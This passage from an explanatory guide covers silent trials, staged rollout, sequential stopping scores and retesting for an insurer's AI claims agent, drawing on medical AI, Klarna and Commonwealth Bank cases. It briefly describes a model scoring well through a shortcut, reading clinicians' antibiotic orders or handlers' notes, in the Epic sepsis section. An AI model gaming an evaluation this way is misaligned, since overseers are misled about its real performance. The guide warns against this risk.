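The new patients were younger and had more obstructions on the right side, but allowing for age and side raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys that it had not used to find the fault. The model scored 0.91 but still flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

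Replaying old claims could easily miss a fault like this, because an archive may store photographs in a different format from the one that customers' phones send.

For each claim in its own silent trial, the insurer should record:

- the file exactly as the agent received it, and the time;
- the version of the agent, including its instructions and tools;
- the decision, the amount, the payee and the agent's confidence;
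- any tool that failed or returned nothing;
- what the claims handler had already done by then.

The agent's payments go to a dummy system, and handlers decide the claims as usual. Their decisions are a weak measure of the correct outcome. Surgery was a weak measure in Toronto for the same reason, since doctors chose who had an operation and some children might have needed one later. The insurer therefore has senior handlers mark a random sample of decisions without knowing who made each one, as in its earlier tests. Some months later, it checks the same claims for appeals, reopened files and payments it had to recover.

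How long the trial should last depends on the number of cases and how much the work varies. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent trial at London's Great Ormond Street Hospital of a model that predicts the length of children's stays. The trial covered 1,052 admissions. The insurer receives that many claims in about three days, but three days might contain a single storm or none. A month is a sensible minimum. If no flood claims arrive in that month, the trial provides no evidence about how the system handles them.

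Silent trials are also useful for agents built on language models. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested one that searches doctors' notes for six side effects of cancer treatment. On 263 past notes, it scored 0.92 for current side effects on F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases a system finds with the share of its findings that are right. Over three silent months and 884 new notes, it scored 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The researchers attribute the decline to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

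El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* and found that strong results on past data often did not last in new settings. They also cite a 2026 review of silent trials, which found that hospitals use the term in different ways and have no formal guidance on running these trials.

### The Epic sepsis model

A model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows what can happen when hospitals skip local testing. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and published the results in 2021 as *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

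Epic's sepsis prediction model had a discrimination of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts on 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, which cites the same study.

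Epic had not miscalculated, but it had defined sepsis differently from the Michigan researchers. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic used hospital billing codes, while the researchers used clinical signs. The researchers also ignored alerts that came after a doctor had stepped in. This matters because the model used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected an infection. The insurer's AI agent could likewise score well by reading a live file after the handler had added notes. The insurer should therefore give the agent a copy of the file from before anyone worked on it.

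*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so one hospital's result predicted another's poorly.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its discrimination ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. This supports the vendor's general point that products improve, although more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

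Local testing was still necessary. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, and 74% to 87% of the patients flagged did not have sepsis. The insurer likewise can't copy another company's confidence threshold for sending claims to review.

The four health systems kept the old version running silently after they switched, which let the researchers compare both on the same patients. The insurer can instead run each new version silently alongside the current one before switching.

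### What a silent trial misses

Nobody acts on the output in a silent trial, so the insurer learns nothing about how people respond to it. Gallifant and colleagues tested this in a separate randomised study, in which 17 research staff reviewed 20 notes, some with the agent's help. With help, the median time per note fell from 7.1 minutes to 4.0, and staff were more likely to get every label right, though their accuracy in grading severity did not clearly change. They also agreed with one another much more often, but this may be partly because they saw the same suggestions.

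As with replay, conversations stop at the agent's first question, and customers can't change what they claim in response to the agent.

Acting on the output can also change the evidence. El Arab and colleagues describe how a successful medical warning may look like a false alarm, because doctors treat the patient and the predicted illness never appears. For the insurer, a mistake may instead look like a success. If the agent refuses a valid claim, the customer may give up, and the refusal then looks correct because nobody appealed. A silent trial can't measure how often this would happen, since the handler pays the claim anyway. After release, the insurer has to check a sample of refusals itself instead of waiting for appeals.

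### Widening in stages

Because of these gaps, the agent should start with a small share of real work. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in reproductive health, recommends a silent phase, then a pilot of the workflow, then a study of outcomes against a comparison group, with limits for suspending the system set beforehand. For the insurer's 10,000 claims a month, the plan might be:

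| Stage | Share of claims | What the agent does | Claims in one month | Chance of seeing a 1-in-2,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | 20% | Nothing that anyone sees | 2,000 | 63% |
| Assisted | 5% | Prepares decisions, and a handler approves each one | 500 | 22% |
| Small release | 10% | Decides claims up to $2,000 that the oversight policy accepts | 1,000 | 39% |
| Wide release | 40% | The same | 4,000 | 86% |
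| Full release | 90% | The same | 9,000 | 99% |

Each stage lasts at least a month and needs at least 500 marked claims. The insurer widens the release only if the decisions customers receive meet the 8% limit when measured by the method below, wrong refusals are no more common than among claims handlers, and there has been no severe failure. It should also confirm that reviewers still catch enough of the mistakes it plants in their queue and can keep up with the work.

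The small release would probably miss such a rare failure, as the last column shows, so a system that passes it should not go straight to full release.

The insurer should assign claims to the agent at random, for example by the last digits of the claim number. If handlers chose which claims to send, they might keep the awkward ones and make the agent look better than it is. The 10% of claims that never go to the agent are a permanent comparison group. If complaints rise among the agent's customers but not in this group, a storm or a price increase is unlikely to be the cause.

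If the agent would gain the insurer $22,000 a month at full volume, waiting four months for full release costs about $77,000 in forgone gains. One month of full release would lose roughly the same amount if the agent turned out to have the $20,000 failure and there were no payment cap.

### Looking at the results more than once

Managers will want to see the results every week, but stopping the trial as soon as an ordinary statistical test looks good makes the test too easy to pass. One remedy is a running score that stays valid however often anyone checks it.

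The score starts at 1. Each correct decision multiplies it by 0.94/0.92, or about 1.02, and each wrong one by 0.06/0.08, or 0.75. After c correct decisions and e errors,

score = (0.94/0.92)ᶜ × (0.06/0.08)ᵉ

The insurer may widen the release once the score reaches 20.

The score behaves like a gambler's money. If the true error rate is exactly 8%, the score stays the same on average (0.92 × 0.94/0.92 + 0.08 × 0.06/0.08 = 1), and at any higher error rate it falls on average. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20, however long the game lasts. An agent at or above the 8% limit therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever passing a given stage. The 6% in the formula is the error rate the insurer hopes for. A different figure would change how quickly a good agent passes but not the 5% maximum, provided that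 the insurer chooses it beforehand.

With 25 errors in 500 marked claims, the score is 20.6 and the agent passes. With 26, the score is 15.1, and the insurer can keep marking until it reaches 20. A single test fixed at 500 claims would allow 29 errors, four more than this test, which lets the insurer check the score at any time. An agent with a true error rate of 5% needs about 500 marked claims on average to pass, and one at 6% needs about 1,000.

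Related claims, such as 100 from one storm, can break the guarantee, as they can in simpler tests.

### When to stop or go back

The insurer can use a second score to detect when the agent is getting too many claims wrong. Each error multiplies the score by 0.12/0.08, or 1.5, and each correct decision by 0.88/0.92, or about 0.96. If it reaches 20, the insurer returns to the previous stage. The insurer resets this score to 1 each month, because otherwise several good months could hide a later rise in errors. An agent within the 8% limit then has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month.

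The score needs about 315 marked claims to detect an error rate of 12%, and about 65 to detect one of 20%. At 500 marked claims a month, spread evenly, that means about 19 days and four days. Some events should stop the agent at once:

- a payment to the wrong person, or a second payment for the same claim;
- a payment above the cap, which means that the cap has failed;
- a policy database or other essential tool that is unavailable;
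- a change of version that nobody approved.

The insurer should practise switching the agent off before the small release, and it needs enough handlers to take back the agent's claims, up to 9,000 a month at full release. A company that lets its staff go as soon as the agent seems to work may be unable to reverse the rollout.

### What firms do

Most firms that use agents limit how much the agents do without human intervention. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 306 practitioners in 2025, based its main results on the 86 whose systems were in use or in a pilot, and included 20 case studies. Of the 60 who reported how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said ten or fewer. Teams often released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes there did less harm and experts were nearby.

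In the same survey, 74% of the 31 respondents who answered the question said they rely on people to check whether the agent's work is correct. With so few answers, the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. Respondents could choose more than one method, and 52% used a language model as a judge. In the case studies, every team that used a model as a judge also had people review some of the results.

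Formal testing was less common. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with known answers and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. Only 39% of survey respondents compared their agent with existing software or with people. Most of the teams studied had managed to put an agent to work, and many of them came from the researchers' own networks, so we can't tell from the survey whether less careful teams failed more often.

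Some firms seem to have become more cautious about letting AI agents make changes without human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they let some changes go live on automated checks alone, or were building towards it within a year. In August, the figure was 56%, including 32% who already did it.

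A 19-point fall in a month is suspiciously large. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of its own readers and panel members, who chose to take part. August's 140 respondents included more people with the final say on AI purchases, although the figure fell in that group too, from 88% to 61%. The August figure alone has a margin of error of about nine points, because it excludes the 16% of respondents whose organisations have no such agents. The surveys are better evidence that opinion is divided than of how fast it is changing.

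Among August respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% said that at least one system had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers in the past year. This supports expanding a rollout in stages after a system passes its tests. It doesn't mean that most tests are useless, because a company with dozens of releases could easily have one such failure.

There are few independent accounts of individual rollouts. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, warns that most published results come from vendors or the companies deploying the agents. At the ride-hailing company Lyft, one of his examples, customer-support experts write instructions for simple agents. Engineers review the instructions and data scientists test them before they go live. People handle sensitive issues such as fraud and safety.

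### Two rollouts that companies cut back

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the job cuts and apologised, admitting it had misjudged whether it still needed the roles.

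A comparison group would probably have settled the dispute before anyone lost a job. The bank could have sent a random half of callers to the bot and the rest straight to staff, then compared the staff time each group used over the next few weeks, including repeat calls. The comparison group matters because calls can fall from one month to the next for reasons unrelated to the bot. Repeat calls matter because a bot can answer thousands of calls without saving much work if the same customers ring back.

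In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna said customers were as satisfied as with human staff and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

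Klarna's early figures showed little sign of trouble. The assistant may have handled the easier chats, so equal overall satisfaction could have hidden worse service on hard ones. A better test would have split chats randomly between the assistant and human agents, with experts scoring the difficult chats separately without knowing who had handled them. But Siemiatkowski's explanation suggests that the problem was partly the standard Klarna used to judge the assistant. If that standard was mainly cost, a better measure of quality would not have helped unless Klarna had set a minimum quality level beforehand.

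### How evidence ages

Even a careful test becomes less informative over time, and a drop in scores can come from the graders as well as the agent. Zhang and Esposito's *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) separated these two causes for an agent that interviews job applicants by video. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026, using a checklist with nine groups of items, such as pauses, interruptions and frozen video.

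The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month. But a stricter reviewer had joined in May and scored about half of each later batch. His scores were 0.79 standard deviations below his colleague's on the same batches, and this overlap meant Zhang and Esposito could estimate the gap and remove it. After the adjustment, the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole period. Between 9 May and 10 August, it improved by 0.48, but the change of reviewers lowered the raw average by 0.34, which hid most of the gain.

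No single correction would have worked, because the new reviewer was much stricter about pauses, similarly strict about frozen video and more lenient about critical failures. Overlap between reviewers also can't reveal a change they all share. If both had slowly become more lenient, the agent would have seemed to improve. The insurer can check for this by mixing 50 claims from the first test into each later batch and having its markers score them again.

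An average can also improve while the worst failures become more common. After an update on 12 April, the interviewing agent's checklist score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the share of interviews with a critical failure rose by 4.7 percentage points. Some of these failures may have been faults in the recording rather than the interview.

Most of the change in the checklist score happened between the company's logged updates. The largest jump came around 1 June, seven weeks after the last logged update. The researchers could not tell whether someone had changed a setting outside the code, the vendor had changed the model without changing its name, or the applicants were different.

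From this unexplained movement, they estimated how long a test result stays useful if nobody tests again. Uncertainty about the agent grows each week, and the result is out of date once that uncertainty is as large as a change the company would care about:

weeks = (D² − P) / q

D is the size of that change, P is the uncertainty left just after the last test (as a variance), and q is the variance added each week. With D = 0.20 (the size of the April improvement), P ≈ 0.003 and q ≈ 0.0074, the answer is five weeks.

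The five-week estimate is very rough, with a 95% range of 1 to 21 weeks. The agent changed in a few jumps rather than gradually, so it could have changed the day after a test or not for months. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to use as a rule for other agents, but it is a reason to distrust a year-old result even when the change log is empty. The insurer can estimate its own figure from its monthly marked samples.

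The company also scored test versions of the agent before release. Reviewers' overall impression of one version fell from 8.5 out of 10 in May to 2.9 by the end of June, while engineers were working on how it handled dropped calls. The fault never reached applicants. The checklist scores barely moved, so the insurer's markers should also give each claim an overall rating and note anything that seems wrong.

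### When to test again

Some changes call for a new test straight away, and the insurer can match the test to what has changed:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, or a new harness | Everything, including the confidence threshold, then a silent trial beside the old version |
| New instructions or tools | Held-out claims, past failures, and the faults that affect payments |
| New photo format, form or database | A short silent trial on live files |
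| New policy wording or law | The answer key first, then the claims it affects |
| New kind of claim or customer | That group, starting from zero |
| New markers, or a new grading model | A shared set of claims marked by both old and new |
| Fewer reviewers, or a much longer queue | Planted mistakes at the new workload |
| No known change | A random sample every month |

The first row covers upgrades that look harmless. Pan and colleagues found that newer models could break an agent built around an older one, and one team ran old and new models side by side for this reason. The insurer should ask its vendor how long the previous version will stay available, because it cannot return to a version the vendor has switched off.

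### Approving updates in advance

Repeating the whole release decision for every update would be slow, and the insurer might be tempted to skip it. The insurer could avoid this by adapting the FDA's predetermined change control plans, which let a device maker have future changes authorised in advance.

The FDA's guidance asks for three parts. The first describes each change. The second is a protocol covering the data, any retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update reaches users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. An insurer could write a similar plan for the most common update, a newer model from the same vendor:

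| Part of the plan | What the insurer writes |
|---|---|
| The change | The vendor may replace the model. The tools, the payment cap and the kinds of claim stay the same. |
| Data | 1,000 held-out claims that nobody has used to build or tune the agent, with new ones for each update |
| Tests | At most 60 wrong decisions after review, no severe failures, and no more wrong refusals than claims handlers make |
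| Release | Two weeks of silent running beside the current version, then 10% of claims, then 40% |
| Risks | The new model may be confident about different claims, so the insurer sets the review threshold again on separate claims before the test |
| Going back | The old version stays available for three months |

An update must meet every condition to go ahead, but it doesn't need a new decision by senior managers. Letting the agent decide flood claims or pay up to $10,000 would be outside the plan and would need a full release decision.

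The FDA is independent of the manufacturers whose plans it approves, but an insurer approves its own plans, so someone outside the project team should sign the plan and check from time to time that the team has followed it.

An agent that writes notes after every claim doesn't fit this plan, because each note creates a new, untested version of the agent. The insurer could have the agent save its notes without using them, then test a month of notes together and release them as one update.
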